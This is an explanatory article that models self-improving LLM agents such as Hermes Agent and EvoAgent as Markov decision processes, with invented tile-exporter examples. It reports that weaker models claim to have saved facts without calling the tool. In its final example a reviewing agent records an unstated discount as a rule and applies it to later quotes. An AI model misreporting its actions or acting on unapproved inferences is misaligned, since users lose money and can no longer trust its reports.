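# Modelling a self-improving LLM agent as a Markov decision process, and the problem of defining its reward

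## Self-improving agents and Markov decision processes

A large language model (LLM) is a program that turns one text into another using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with software that lets it act. The software passes the model's output to tools such as a web search, a mail program or a code interpreter, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. A self-improving agent, as defined here, is an LLM agent that changes its later behaviour by rewriting its own stored memory, user profile or skills, usually without changing its weights.

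Designers often describe a self-improving agent as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Each action may bring a reward and changes the situation in which the agent chooses its next action. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

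### How an agent improves while its weights stay fixed

An LLM by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it a stateless engine in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* and write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, meaning everything around the model (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Behaviour depends on both, so changing Σ alone can change what the agent does. Suppose an exporter tells an agent on Monday that German buyers get their prices in euros. If the agent writes that sentence into a file, and the software puts the file into the model's input on Tuesday, the agent can write that day's quotation in euros with the same weights.

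*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) counts an update as self-evolution only if, among other conditions, it persists and changes the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions). The note about euros qualifies, but an instruction that the model follows only until the conversation ends does not.

Nous Research's open-source *Hermes Agent* works this way. It runs in a terminal, a desktop application or a messaging service, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and more than twenty other providers. Its built-in memory consists of two short text files, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*. MEMORY.md holds up to 2,200 characters of the agent's notes on its surroundings, conventions and lessons from earlier work. USER.md holds up to 1,375 characters on the user's preferences, communication style and expectations. At the start of each session, the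 software copies both files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The agent can use a tool to add, patch or remove entries during a session. These edits are saved to disk immediately, but the system prompt does not change until the next session.

A write happens only when the tool actually changes the file. According to the manual, weaker models often reply that they have saved a fact without calling the tool, so the file is unchanged and the next session starts without the fact. If the file is full, the tool returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or delete old entries before it can add a new one.

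The agent stores longer procedures as skills. A skill in Hermes is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, describes when to use the procedure, its steps, known pitfalls and how to check the result. The folder can also contain reference files and scripts. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent starts with a list of skill names and short descriptions and loads the full text of a skill only when it needs it. The system prompt includes an instruction to save a skill when the agent has worked out a workflow worth repeating, including when it has found a way past errors or the user has corrected it. After a turn, a background review may also reread the conversation and write to memory or patch a skill. By default, these writes don't need approval, but the user can choose to require it.

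The stored files do change the agent's behaviour. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gave Hermes Agent tasks it had already seen, and the agent loaded a skill on at least 174 of 175 of them at every level of reasoning effort. It called its code tool between 1.8 and 2.7 times per task on average, against 8.4 to 15.4 times for a version with no stored files. Yet the stored files neither helped nor hurt measurably on these repeated tasks. On *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, Hermes did score higher with persistence on than off, by 0.13 ± 0.04 over three runs with one model. The tasks probably explain part of the difference between the two findings, since *PAST-Bench* scores memory and updating directly, and a stored fact may be most of the answer to such a task.

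Whether an agent writes skills also depends on its underlying model. In *MerchantBench* (2026), where Hermes ran a simulated shop, the agent wrote a skill for the job in 17 of 24 runs. It did so in every run with GPT-5.6 Sol and in none with Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the skills contained revised rules and evidence for the changes, while others accumulated unstructured and duplicate notes. "Self-improving" therefore describes a mechanism, and whether the writes make an agent better has to be measured.

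### A trade assistant for one exporter

Consider an assistant that serves a single exporter, a small maker of ceramic tiles. A session is one conversation and lasts 50 steps. A step is one action and its result, for instance looking up a tariff, loading a skill, drafting an email or writing a note. Between sessions the assistant keeps:

- a profile file, which records that the exporter sells floor tiles, mostly to Germany and Chile, and likes short emails;
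- a memory file, which records that a buyer in Hamburg asked for samples in March and that a shipment to Chile sat at customs for want of a certificate;
- three skills, for preparing a quotation, preparing customs papers and analysing a new market.

The weights, the tools and the software that assembles the prompt never change. So if the second session goes better than the first on the same kind of request, and the reason isn't luck or an easier buyer, the improvement must come from those files.

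The set-up follows a real foreign trade assistant, described in *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The assistant keeps a profile, a long-term memory and skills for each user, and limits self-improvement to these. The paper's test queries include questions about quotations, customs clearance, market analysis and payment risk.

### The parts of a Markov decision process

One small job is enough to show every part of an MDP. The exporter has sent a quotation and the buyer has not replied. Each week the assistant can send a reminder or wait. An MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ), and with invented numbers the five parts look like this:

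- **S, the states.** The deal is open, won or lost. Once it is won or lost, the episode ends.
- **A, the actions.** Remind or wait.
- **P, the transition probabilities.** P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. From an open deal, a reminder wins the order with probability 0.3, loses the buyer with probability 0.1 and leaves the deal open with probability 0.6. For waiting the figures are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.
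- **R, the reward function.** It assigns a number to each transition: 1 when the order arrives, 0 otherwise.
- **γ, the discount factor.** A number between 0 and 1, here 0.9, that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always remind" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time t as the discounted sum of the rewards from then on:

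Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the order arrives in response to the third reminder, the return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An order in response to the first reminder would give a return of 1.

Nobody knows in advance which reminder will work, so the agent maximises its expected return. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s when the agent follows that policy. For "always remind", the value of an open deal satisfies V = 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × V. The first term is the chance of an order this week. The second is the chance that the deal stays open, times the discounted value of an open deal a week later. Solving gives V ≈ 0.65. "Always wait" gives V = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × V, or about 0.36, so reminding is the better policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

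In Murphy's account, discounting with γ below 1 keeps the sum of bounded rewards finite even if the process never ends, and it gives the agent a reason to reach its goal sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of roughly ten steps.

The Markov assumption, as stated in *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is that the probability of the next state (P) and the reward (R) depend only on the present state and action. In the example, a reminder has a 0.3 chance of success whether it is the first or the fifth. But real buyers lose patience with repeated reminders. If a fifth one mostly annoys them, its chance of success depends on how many came before, and the three-state model breaks the assumption.

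A standard fix is to include the relevant history in the state, for example "open, no reminders so far" or "open, one reminder so far". Murphy notes that this can always restore the Markov property, in the extreme case by including the entire past. But adding history makes the state larger, and a state that contains the entire past never occurs twice, so an agent can hardly learn from experience what to do in it.

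### When part of the state is hidden

So far the assistant has known whether the deal is open. Now suppose a buyer orders from a competitor without telling the assistant. The assistant gets no reply, just as it would if the buyer were still deciding.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the states and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, but the agent receives observations in place of the state. The definition therefore adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one. A policy takes as input the history of observations and actions, or a summary of that history, instead of the true state.

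The ideal summary is the belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. With the same numbers and a deal that is certainly open at the start, the probability that it is still open after one unanswered reminder is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. This falls to 0.52 after three unanswered reminders and 0.37 after four, even though the observation is the same each week. Murphy points out that the belief state contains all that an optimal policy needs, but that computing both the belief state and the policy is "wildly intractable" in general. The belief state is easy to compute with only two hidden possibilities, but computing it over everything that might be true of an exporter, a dozen buyers and two customs offices is infeasible.

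Gao and colleagues accordingly define the environment of a self-evolving agent, including the user, as a POMDP. That seems the more accurate starting point for the trade assistant too, because the exporter's real preferences and the buyers' intentions are not in its files. A line in the memory file such as "Hamburg buyer silent since March, probably lost" partly serves as a belief state, though it is written in words and gives no numerical probabilities.

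### Describing, training and proving

Markov decision processes give designers a common language for describing programs that edit text files. Two agents with quite different software can be compared once their designers have specified the state, the available actions and the reward. The formalism can also let designers use reinforcement learning methods and a body of theorems. These benefits have different requirements, and a paper that meets the requirements for one may not meet those for the others.

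Describing a system is the least demanding use of an MDP. Zhang and colleagues write their trade assistant as an MDP with a four-part state and a reward that the running software never computes. The notation is still useful for listing what the system stores and what can change it. Gao and colleagues define reward more loosely, allowing feedback to be either a score or text. Textual feedback can guide the rewriting of a skill, but it can't be discounted by γ and summed over time, so a tuple with textual feedback describes an agent without giving it a return to maximise.

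When P and R are known and there are few states, dynamic programming finds the best policy by solving equations like those for the tile deal. Otherwise, a learning algorithm runs the agent, collects transitions with their numerical rewards, and adjusts the policy to increase the return. Ren and colleagues observe that this approach fits agents whose weights change, because the model then acts as a policy inside a fixed decision process. They think it fits scaffold changes badly, because those alter the process itself. For example, if the assistant gains a tool for offering discounts, the tile deal has a third action, and comparing 0.65 with 0.36 is no longer enough to choose the best action.

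Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by including the profile, memory and skills in the state, so that writing a note is an ordinary transition in a process whose rules do not change. Both treatments are consistent, but they draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. The designer has to choose that boundary, because it is not determined by the definition of an MDP.

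*Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023) cites a result from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook: an MDP with finitely or countably many states has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Hermes caps its memory files at a fixed number of characters, so only finitely many versions of them can exist, even if the number is astronomical. The harder condition to meet is that the agent must be able to observe the state. An assistant that reacts only to the latest observation sees the same silence after the first reminder as after the fifth, so a deterministic rule must do the same thing both times. If each reminder uses up some goodwill, it is better to remind a few times and then stop, which requires a record of how many reminders have gone out. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that an optimal policy exists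 and does not provide a way to find it.

Ren and colleagues describe the Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003 for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It adopts a rewrite only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward, taking into account all possible later rewrites. To produce such a proof, the trade assistant would need a formal description of the tile exporter's buyers and a precise reward, and it has neither. Working systems require less than a proof. The released version of EvoAgent changes a skill only after the user confirms the proposal, and Hermes by default saves the file without confirmation.

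## What goes into the state

The tile deal had three states: open, won and lost. A running assistant needs a much larger state, because what happens next can depend on the conversation in progress, the stored files, and facts about the user and the buyers. Designers of self-improving agents disagree about how much of this to include.

### Three definitions

Zhang and colleagues define the state of EvoAgent, their foreign trade assistant, as a tuple of four parts:

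s = (h, u, S_skills, c)

Here h is the dialogue history, u is the user profile together with the long-term memory, S_skills is the skill library, and c records how far the software has compressed the history. Compression replaces a long conversation with a summary so that it fits into the model's input. Both h and c last for only one session. When the tile exporter opens a new conversation, the agent keeps only what was saved in u and S_skills during earlier sessions.

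Each skill in S_skills has a name, a description, trigger words, instructions, reference files and metadata: a usage count, a success rate and the dates of creation and last change. The metadata are part of the state too. Whenever the software loads the quotation skill, it raises the usage count by one and resets the date of last change.

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps memory separate from the state. Its memory-based MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ, 𝓜), which adds a memory space 𝓜 = (S × A × ℝ)* to the five parts of an ordinary MDP. The asterisk means "any finite sequence of", so a memory is a list of past cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the reward received. States and actions are strings of text. At each step the agent retrieves one case, the LLM uses it to produce an action, and the software adds the new case to the list. The policy π(a | s, M) depends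 on the current memory M, but the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) do not.

Wang (2025), in *Memento 2*, moves the memory into the state. The result is the augmented state

x = (s, M)

in which s is the current task situation and M the agent's whole memory. *Memento-Skills* (2026) uses the same pair, but its M is a library of skills, each made up of a description, prompts and code.

EvoAgent's tuple is an augmented state in this sense, with h and c roughly in the place of s, and u and S_skills in the place of M. Even the memory-based MDP differs from an augmented state mainly in notation, since Zhou and colleagues' value function takes both s and M as arguments.

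### Why the task situation alone is not Markov

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Markov property as a claim about what information the state contains. Once an agent has a memory, the task situation s alone doesn't contain enough information to satisfy that property.

Let s be "a German buyer has asked for a quotation", and suppose, with invented numbers, that the buyer orders with probability 0.5 if the quotation is in euros and 0.2 if it is in dollars. If the memory contains Monday's note that German buyers get their prices in euros, the assistant quotes in euros with probability 0.95. Without the note, the probability is 0.4. The chance of an order is then

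- with the note: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.485
- without the note: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

The task situation is the same in both lines. Predicting whether an order will come requires knowing what the exporter said on Monday, so the sequence of task situations is not Markov.

Despite this failure, the buyer's side of the business is still an MDP over s alone, because an MDP's transition probabilities are conditional on the action. Once the quotation has gone out in euros, the chance of an order is 0.5 whatever the memory file contains. In Wang's model, too, the next task situation depends only on s and the action a. The past enters through the agent's choice of action, so it matters when a designer wants to predict what the agent will do or work out what a note is worth. The designer also has to predict the memory itself, and can't tell what M will contain after the next write without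 knowing what it contains now.

Adding M to the state removes the dependence on the past. The weights are fixed, so s and M together determine the probability of each action. The buyer's response depends on s and the action. The new memory depends on the old one and on what has just happened. Wang treats the LLM as part of the environment, which leaves the agent one decision, namely which case c to retrieve, and writes the transition as

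P(x′ | x, c) = Σₐ p_LLM(a | s, c) · P(s′ | s, a), with x′ = (s′, Write(M, s, a, r))

The LLM chooses an action based on the current situation and the retrieved case, the environment responds, and the software writes the result to memory. This process depends on earlier time steps only through the current situation and memory.

This works only if M contains everything that persists and affects later behaviour, and it is easy to leave something out. The theory in *Memento-Skills* uses the pair (s, M), but the paper's algorithm forms its x from the current task and a file of tips, and keeps the skill library and a table of success rates separately. After a failed task, the algorithm normally patches the skill responsible, but if that skill has had enough trials and its success rate is below a threshold, it creates a new skill. The state therefore has to include the success counts as well, because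 two agents with the same task, tips and skills can end up with different libraries after the same failure if one agent's skill had failed six times before and the other's only once.

Hermes Agent's edits to the file reach the prompt only in the next session, so a Markov state must include both the edited file and the outdated copy still in the prompt.

### What the repair costs

Adding enough history can always restore the Markov property, so the property alone is little evidence that a state is well chosen. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) treats every state as the output of a function Φ that summarises the agent's history. The whole history counts as one such summary, but much shorter ones often suffice. The current board is enough in chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the positions at two successive moments are enough for moving objects, and a count of the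 outcomes is enough for repeated trials with a fixed but unknown success rate.

An append-only memory keeps nearly everything. Wang defines M as a multiset, a collection that can contain the same item more than once, so each write makes M larger and x can never return to an earlier value. If the trade assistant stored a case after each of the 50 steps in a session, it would visit 50 new augmented states. Because no state repeats, it could not estimate the 0.485 above by counting how often this exact state had led to an order. It would have to treat different states as similar, which the Memento agents do by comparing the current task situation with those in stored cases. Wang's convergence result for a changing memory also assumes that the memory stays bounded, but plain appending makes it grow without limit.

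Files that the agent rewrites can, in principle, return to an earlier version. *Memento-Skills* can test a revised skill and restore the previous library if the test fails. EvoAgent's full tuple doesn't recur once the assistant has used a skill, because each use updates the skill's date of last change, even if its instructions stay the same. The state could probably omit the date without losing anything useful, since the software matches skills to requests by trigger words, descriptions and the user's intent as the model interprets it.

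A summary may not need to be Markov. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that an agent can solve a suitably constructed MDP over its summaries and still act almost optimally in the original problem, even if the summaries are not Markov. This holds when histories with the same summary have approximately the same optimal values. For an assistant's files, this suggests checking whether two different pasts can leave the same files behind yet call for different actions, which is a more practical test than the Markov property. A memory file can usually omit last week's weather, for example, because it rarely affects which action is best.

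### A lost price and two exporters

The version of EvoAgent that Zhang and colleagues tested compressed a conversation when it exceeded 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The agent ran for 420 turns and six compressions without errors. Compression preserved the main content but permanently removed some early details.

Suppose that one of those details was a price. Early in a long session, the assistant quoted a Hamburg buyer €11.40 per square metre, and the summary omits the figure. A quote of €12.60 could have led to the same summary, profile, skills and compression level. Now the buyer accepts "your price" and asks for an invoice. If the assistant invoices €12.60, whether the buyer pays or objects depends on the original quote, which is no longer in the state. The discarded part of the conversation would improve the prediction, so the four-part tuple is not Markov here. It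 also fails the practical test, because the right invoice depends on the missing quote. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that has a camera image but not its velocity, so the same image and action can lead to different next states.

The compression level c at least shows that something may be missing, so the assistant can search the sent mail or ask the exporter. These actions are useful only because the price is hidden, and would be wasted steps in a fully observed MDP.

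An append-only memory would still contain the quotation, so Wang's augmented state would remain Markov. However, the LLM's prompt contains only the current situation and the retrieved case. If the retrieval policy picks a case about packaging, the price is in the state but not in the prompt, and the assistant may still invoice the wrong amount. Memento keeps all the details that EvoAgent loses by keeping its history short, but it has to retrieve the right one.

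Even when retrieval and compression work perfectly, the state can lack information that affects how a user responds. Suppose two exporters have identical profiles: floor tiles, Germany and Chile, short emails. The first needs cash this month and would give a 10% discount to close a sale. The second would rather lose the order than lower the price. When the assistant drafts an email offering a discount, the first exporter sends it and the second deletes it. The four-part tuple and the augmented state are the same for both exporters, and a longer history would not help, because the difference has never appeared in any conversation.

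EvoAgent's design makes such cases likely. It updates the profile directly only from information the user has explicitly provided, and it avoids inferring unstated business facts from the tasks. This precaution is sensible, but it means the profile records what the user has said, which can differ greatly from what the user wants.

If each exporter's attitude to discounts never changed, one could describe each exporter by a separate MDP whose transition probabilities the assistant does not know. If the attitude changes with the bank balance, it is a hidden state variable, and the problem is a POMDP. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that an MDP with unknown probabilities also becomes a POMDP when one adds the unknown parameters to the state.

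The state has other hidden parts besides users. A customs office may change its certificate rules without telling the exporter, so that a request that used to succeed now fails. The LLM can also change. Wang treats it as fixed or slowly changing, but a provider may replace the model without changing its name. This would change p_LLM, the probability of each action given the situation and the retrieved case, even though every file stayed the same. The effect could be large, since the writing of skills in *MerchantBench* depended heavily on the model. Adding the model version to the state would solve this if the provider announced each change. Otherwise the version is hidden too, and the assistant could infer it only from changes in its own output.

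### Papers that drop full observability

Some recent papers acknowledge that their agents do not observe the state. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, train an agent to discover skills and then build them into its weights. They begin with an ordinary MDP but add that the LLM sees only a context made up of the task instruction, the interaction history and the latest observation, not the underlying state. They write that this context is generally not a sufficient statistic of the hidden state, meaning it does not retain all the relevant information, and they call the process partially observable. A complete history does contain everything the agent has had a chance to learn, but it lacks whatever the observations never revealed, such as the exporter's need for cash.

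*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by allowing for environments that are non-Markovian, partially observable and non-stationary (their rules change over time). Its agent operates phone apps, which change independently of it, and some of its actions, such as posting on social media, leave traces that resetting the phone does not remove. The agent, the environment and the reward are all functions of the full history. The "agent state" is the output of a function ψ that turns this history into a prompt of limited length. In the current version, ψ keeps only the most recent interactions.

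This is Hutter's Φ applied to prompts. It separates the text the agent has from the situation the world is in, which readers tend to confuse when a single letter s stands for both. However, theorems about MDPs no longer apply automatically. Zhang and colleagues take an intermediate position. They call EvoAgent's state space "approximately observable", but their tuple has no observation set or observation probabilities, so formally it is still an MDP.

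### Beliefs as part of the state

The idea of treating what an agent has learned as part of its state is much older than LLMs. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace it to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. In that approach, the agent does not know the transition probabilities, and its "hyperstate" consists of the ordinary state and an information pattern, which summarises what the agent has learned about those probabilities.

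The modern version is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the second part of the pair is a belief, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities. According to *Knowledge is reward* (2021), the optimal policy in such a problem is not Markov in the ordinary state, because what the agent knows depends on past transitions. It becomes Markov when the belief is added to the state. Wang uses the same fix, adding M to the state.

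Suppose the assistant can open its emails to new buyers with a price or with a photograph. Long experience shows that price-first emails get a reply with probability 0.52, but nobody has tried photo-first emails. Duff and Barto represent beliefs about an unknown rate like this with a beta distribution, which has two parameters. With (1, 1), every reply rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each reply adds one to the first parameter, each unanswered email adds one to the second, and the expected reply rate is the first divided by their sum. Starting from (1, 1), a single reply changes the belief to (2, 1), with an expected rate of 2/3, while a single unanswered email changes it to (1, 2), with an expected rate of 1/3.

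With one buyer left to contact, the price-first email is better, by 0.52 to 0.50. With two buyers and no discounting, it is not:

- price first: 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04 expected replies
- photograph first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.52 ≈ 1.09 expected replies

If the photograph gets a reply, the assistant uses it again, and if not, it goes back to the price. Trying the photograph is worthwhile for what the assistant learns. The equation for the optimal value, as Murphy gives it, includes this benefit automatically:

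V*(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V*(s′, b′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The symbol b is the agent's present belief, and b′ is the belief after it sees s′ and updates b by Bayes' rule. Duff (2002) notes in *Optimal learning* that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and he uses simulation and function approximation to get around this difficulty.

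An append-only memory is close to this model. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) uses the complete history as the second part of the pair and computes the belief from it. If the environment's probabilities are fixed and Wang's agent observes s and stores every transition, M contains all the data that Bayes' rule needs. Wang also compares memory with a belief state, but the agent has no explicit prior (a starting belief) and never applies Bayes' rule. It retrieves a case and lets the LLM decide how to use it.

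A file of written notes may omit information that the state needs. The note "photo-first emails work well" might rest on one reply to one email or on 40 replies to 60 emails. As beta distributions these are (2, 1) and (41, 21), with expected reply rates of 0.67 and 0.66. One more unanswered email lowers the first rate to 0.50 but the second only to 0.65. Unless the note includes the counts, the agent can't tell how far to lower its estimate. EvoAgent has fields for the usage count and success rate of each skill, but in the open-source release the success rate starts at 1.0 and the software never updates it automatically.

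Bayes' rule gives exactly one new belief for each old belief and observation, whereas an LLM that edits a file may word the same event differently on different runs, record it twice or overwrite something that still mattered. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the hyperstate as a sufficient statistic for the process, but an LLM's notes are not guaranteed to be one. Their effect also depends on which model reads them, since two models may draw different conclusions from a phrase like "probably lost".

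Notes have one clear advantage over a belief distribution, which covers only the possibilities its designer included in the model. An assistant can write down that one customs officer in Valparaíso wants the certificate stapled to the invoice, which no designer would have listed in advance. For work as varied as foreign trade, that flexibility is probably worth more than exact probabilities, especially since exact Bayesian planning is infeasible.

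The assistant gives up a principled way of deciding when to ask questions. A Bayes-adaptive policy asks the exporter about discounts if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. EvoAgent follows fixed rules. It asks about main products and target markets in the first conversation, and after each task it adds one or two suggestions for completing the profile. It will learn that an exporter needs cash this month only if one of those prompts brings it up or the exporter volunteers it.

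## How memory, profile and skills change from one state to the next

The transition rule for the tile deal was a short list of probabilities. EvoAgent's rule must also specify how each step changes the dialogue history, the stored files and the compression level.

### One step of EvoAgent, line by line

Zhang and colleagues describe the step from time t to time t + 1 with four updates. With S short for the skill library S_skills, the updates are:

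1. h̃ₜ₊₁ = append(hₜ, aₜ, resultₜ)
2. (hₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) = compress(h̃ₜ₊₁, cₜ)
3. uₜ₊₁ = f_u(uₜ, h̃ₜ₊₁)
4. Sₜ₊₁ = f_s(Sₜ, h̃ₜ₊₁)

Line 1 adds the latest action and its result to the dialogue history. If the assistant looks up the Chilean tariff on floor tiles, the action is the call to the tariff tool and the result is the rate it returns. The tilde marks the extended history before any compression.

Line 2 compares the length of that history with a threshold. If the history is shorter than the threshold, both it and c stay the same. Otherwise, the software replaces the history with a structured summary and an index of things the assistant can fetch again, such as files, links and skills, and updates c.

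Lines 3 and 4 update the stored files. Both functions read h̃, so a fact in the latest message can still reach the profile even if compression drops it in the same step. Facts dropped by an earlier compression are already missing from h̃, so the €11.40 quotation to the Hamburg buyer is kept only if the assistant saves it before the summary replaces the conversation.

On most steps, f_u and f_s return their input unchanged. The profile and memory change only when the agent calls a tool that edits them, and the skills change only when the user confirms a proposal. In a 50-step session with two saved notes and one confirmed skill change, the history changes 50 times, u twice and S once. As a small exception, loading a skill also updates its usage count.

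### Where the randomness enters

Once the action and its result are known, the four updates leave nothing to chance. Zhang and colleagues locate the randomness of P in the action that the LLM chooses and in the result that tools or the user return. Strictly, P(s′ | s, a) is conditional on the action, so the randomness in choosing it belongs to the policy. Only the result is left for P:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(result | s, a) · 1[the four updates turn s, a and result into s′]

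The sum runs over all possible results, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant asks the exporter to approve a change to the quotation skill, and the exporter says yes with probability 0.7. The library then contains the new version with probability 0.7 and the old one with probability 0.3.

The wording of a note is part of the action, because the LLM supplies the text when it calls the memory tool. Differences in wording between runs therefore come from the policy, while the edit to the file is mechanical. A misleading note is a bad action, and a suitable reward could in principle discourage it.

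Compression fits the equation less well because, in the released version, an LLM writes the summary and can produce different summaries from the same history. Line 2 is deterministic only if the LLM's output is deterministic or the summary counts as part of an action. Zhang and colleagues list compression among the agent's actions, but their equation puts it in the transition.

### Who may write what

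EvoAgent has three write paths, which differ in how much the user has to approve.

- The agent writes explicit facts directly. If the exporter mentions selling to Austria, the profile tool adds Austria to the profile.
- The agent offers inferred profile changes as suggestions. If several conversations point to a correction that the user has never stated, the system shows the correction and applies it only after the user agrees.
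- The agent can only propose a skill change. The server validates and stores the proposal and shows the user every file it would write. The change takes effect when the user confirms it.

When the user confirms a proposal, the software applies the stored copy, so the user gets the version that was on the screen. The software refuses an update if the skill has changed since the proposal, and it keeps one previous version so that the user can undo a change. Skills are subject to the strictest rule because they have the widest reach. A skill directs a whole procedure and can also determine which plugins the software makes available. This rule also limits the agent's influence over its own reward. The release includes 55 unit tests of this workflow, which check, for instance, that an unconfirmed proposal does not become a skill, but they don't measure whether confirmed skills improve the work.

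Long-term memory has a looser rule than skills. The memory tool writes to it at the user's request or during a review, and the user doesn't have to confirm the entry.

The four-part tuple omits proposals that are waiting for confirmation. Two exporters can have the same history, files and compression level while only one has a proposal waiting. Clicking "confirm" changes that exporter's library, while the other has nothing to confirm. A Markov state would have to include waiting proposals, and also the previous version of each skill, since the undo button can restore it.

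Some profile, memory and skill updates happen after the conversation, in what Zhang and colleagues call the offline loop. It starts on demand, either through a memory-update action or when the main agent delegates the job to a reviewing sub-agent. The reviewer receives the session's history and the tools for proposing these updates, and has at most ten turns. It is instructed to record only explicit, reliable information, but the published pseudocode contains no separate check, so the reviewing model determines what counts as explicit. In the pseudocode, the reviewer also receives the history after any compression. If the loop is never started, only what the assistant saved during the session remains.

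Other products save memories at different times. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of long-term memory, ChatGPT may extract memories at each turn of a conversation and Claude at the end of a session. Saving later lets the model take account of corrections the user made in the meantime, but saving earlier is safer if the session breaks off or compression removes the fact from the context.

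### Appending, and rewriting after a failure

Memento's write rule is much simpler, since Zhou and colleagues only append cases:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(sₜ, aₜ, rₜ)}

The rule requires no judgement about what to keep and never damages an old entry. But Zhou and colleagues warn of a "swamping problem" in systems that keep adding cases without selection, where the burden of retrieval eventually outweighs the benefit of the extra cases.

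*Memento-Skills* replaces the append with a loop that rewrites skills after failures. For each task, the algorithm does the following:

1. Combine the task with a file of general tips, and let a router choose a skill. If none fits, the system can create one.
2. Carry out the task with that skill.
3. Have a judge compare the answer with the correct one, and update the skill's success rate. If the answer is right, go to the next task.
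4. After a failure, add a general tip to the file.
5. Have an LLM read the record of the attempt and the judge's reasons, and blame the skill most responsible.
6. If that skill has had enough trials and its success rate is below a threshold, create a new skill. Otherwise rewrite the files of the existing one.
7. Generate a test case, run the changed skill on it and have the judge score the result. If the test fails, restore the old version.
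8. Try the original task again. If it still fails, repeat from step 4, up to a fixed number of rounds.

In the paper's experiments, the full loop did better than a version that never rewrote skills. But the loop depends on step 3, and a trade assistant has no correct answer to compare a sales email with. The safeguard in step 7 is also narrow, because one generated case can show that a rewritten quotation skill still runs but probably won't reveal that it now handles Chilean orders badly. The rollback covers only the skill. The algorithm has no step that removes a tip, so a misleading one stays in the file and becomes part of the input for every later task.

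MSCE, the system in *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), requires more evidence before it creates a skill. It first stores individual steps, and it writes a general procedure only when similar steps from a minimum number of different episodes support it. The procedure becomes a skill if steps that used it scored better than comparable steps that didn't, and if recent evidence fits it without a major rewrite. A deterministic program then checks that the draft skill cites real evidence and names only tools that occur in that evidence.

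MSCE estimates a skill's reliability as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). This is the expected success rate under the beta distribution from the photo-first email example, starting at (1, 1). One success in one trial gives 0.67, whereas *Memento-Skills* would record a success rate of 1.

### Three sessions with the tile exporter

The following invented sessions use EvoAgent's write rules and start from the files described earlier. The exporter starts a review after each one.

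In the first session, the exporter mentions that German buyers get their prices in euros, and the assistant adds this to the profile. The exporter also takes 5% off a quotation for the Hamburg buyer, because the tiles are the last pallets of a discontinued colour. Afterwards, the reviewer proposes adding the euro rule to the quotation skill, and the exporter confirms. The reviewer also saves the note "Gives German buyers 5% off" in memory, although the exporter never said that. Such an inference would have needed approval before it was added to the profile.

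In the second session, a buyer in Munich asks for 800 square metres at €12, an order worth €9,600. The assistant reads the note and deducts 5%, or €480, and the exporter sends the quotation without noticing. The reviewer now sees two discounted German orders, so it strengthens the note and proposes adding the discount to the quotation skill. The exporter rejects the proposal, so the skill doesn't change, but the strengthened note stays in the memory file.

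In the third session, the exporter mentions that they have started selling to Austria. A buyer in Cologne asks for a price, and the assistant deducts 5% again. This time the exporter objects. The assistant corrects the draft and saves a note about Cologne, but does not change the general rule.

| | Profile | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Floor tiles; Germany and Chile; short emails | Hamburg buyer asked for samples in March; Chile shipment held at customs for want of a certificate | Quotation, customs papers, market analysis |
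| After session 1 | Adds: German buyers get prices in euros | Adds: "Gives German buyers 5% off" | Quotation skill now includes the euro rule |
| After session 2 | No change | The discount note becomes "Standard 5% discount for German buyers (Hamburg, Munich)" | No change; exporter rejected the discount rule |
| After session 3 | Adds: sells to Austria | Adds: "Cologne buyer: no discount"; the standard discount remains | No change |

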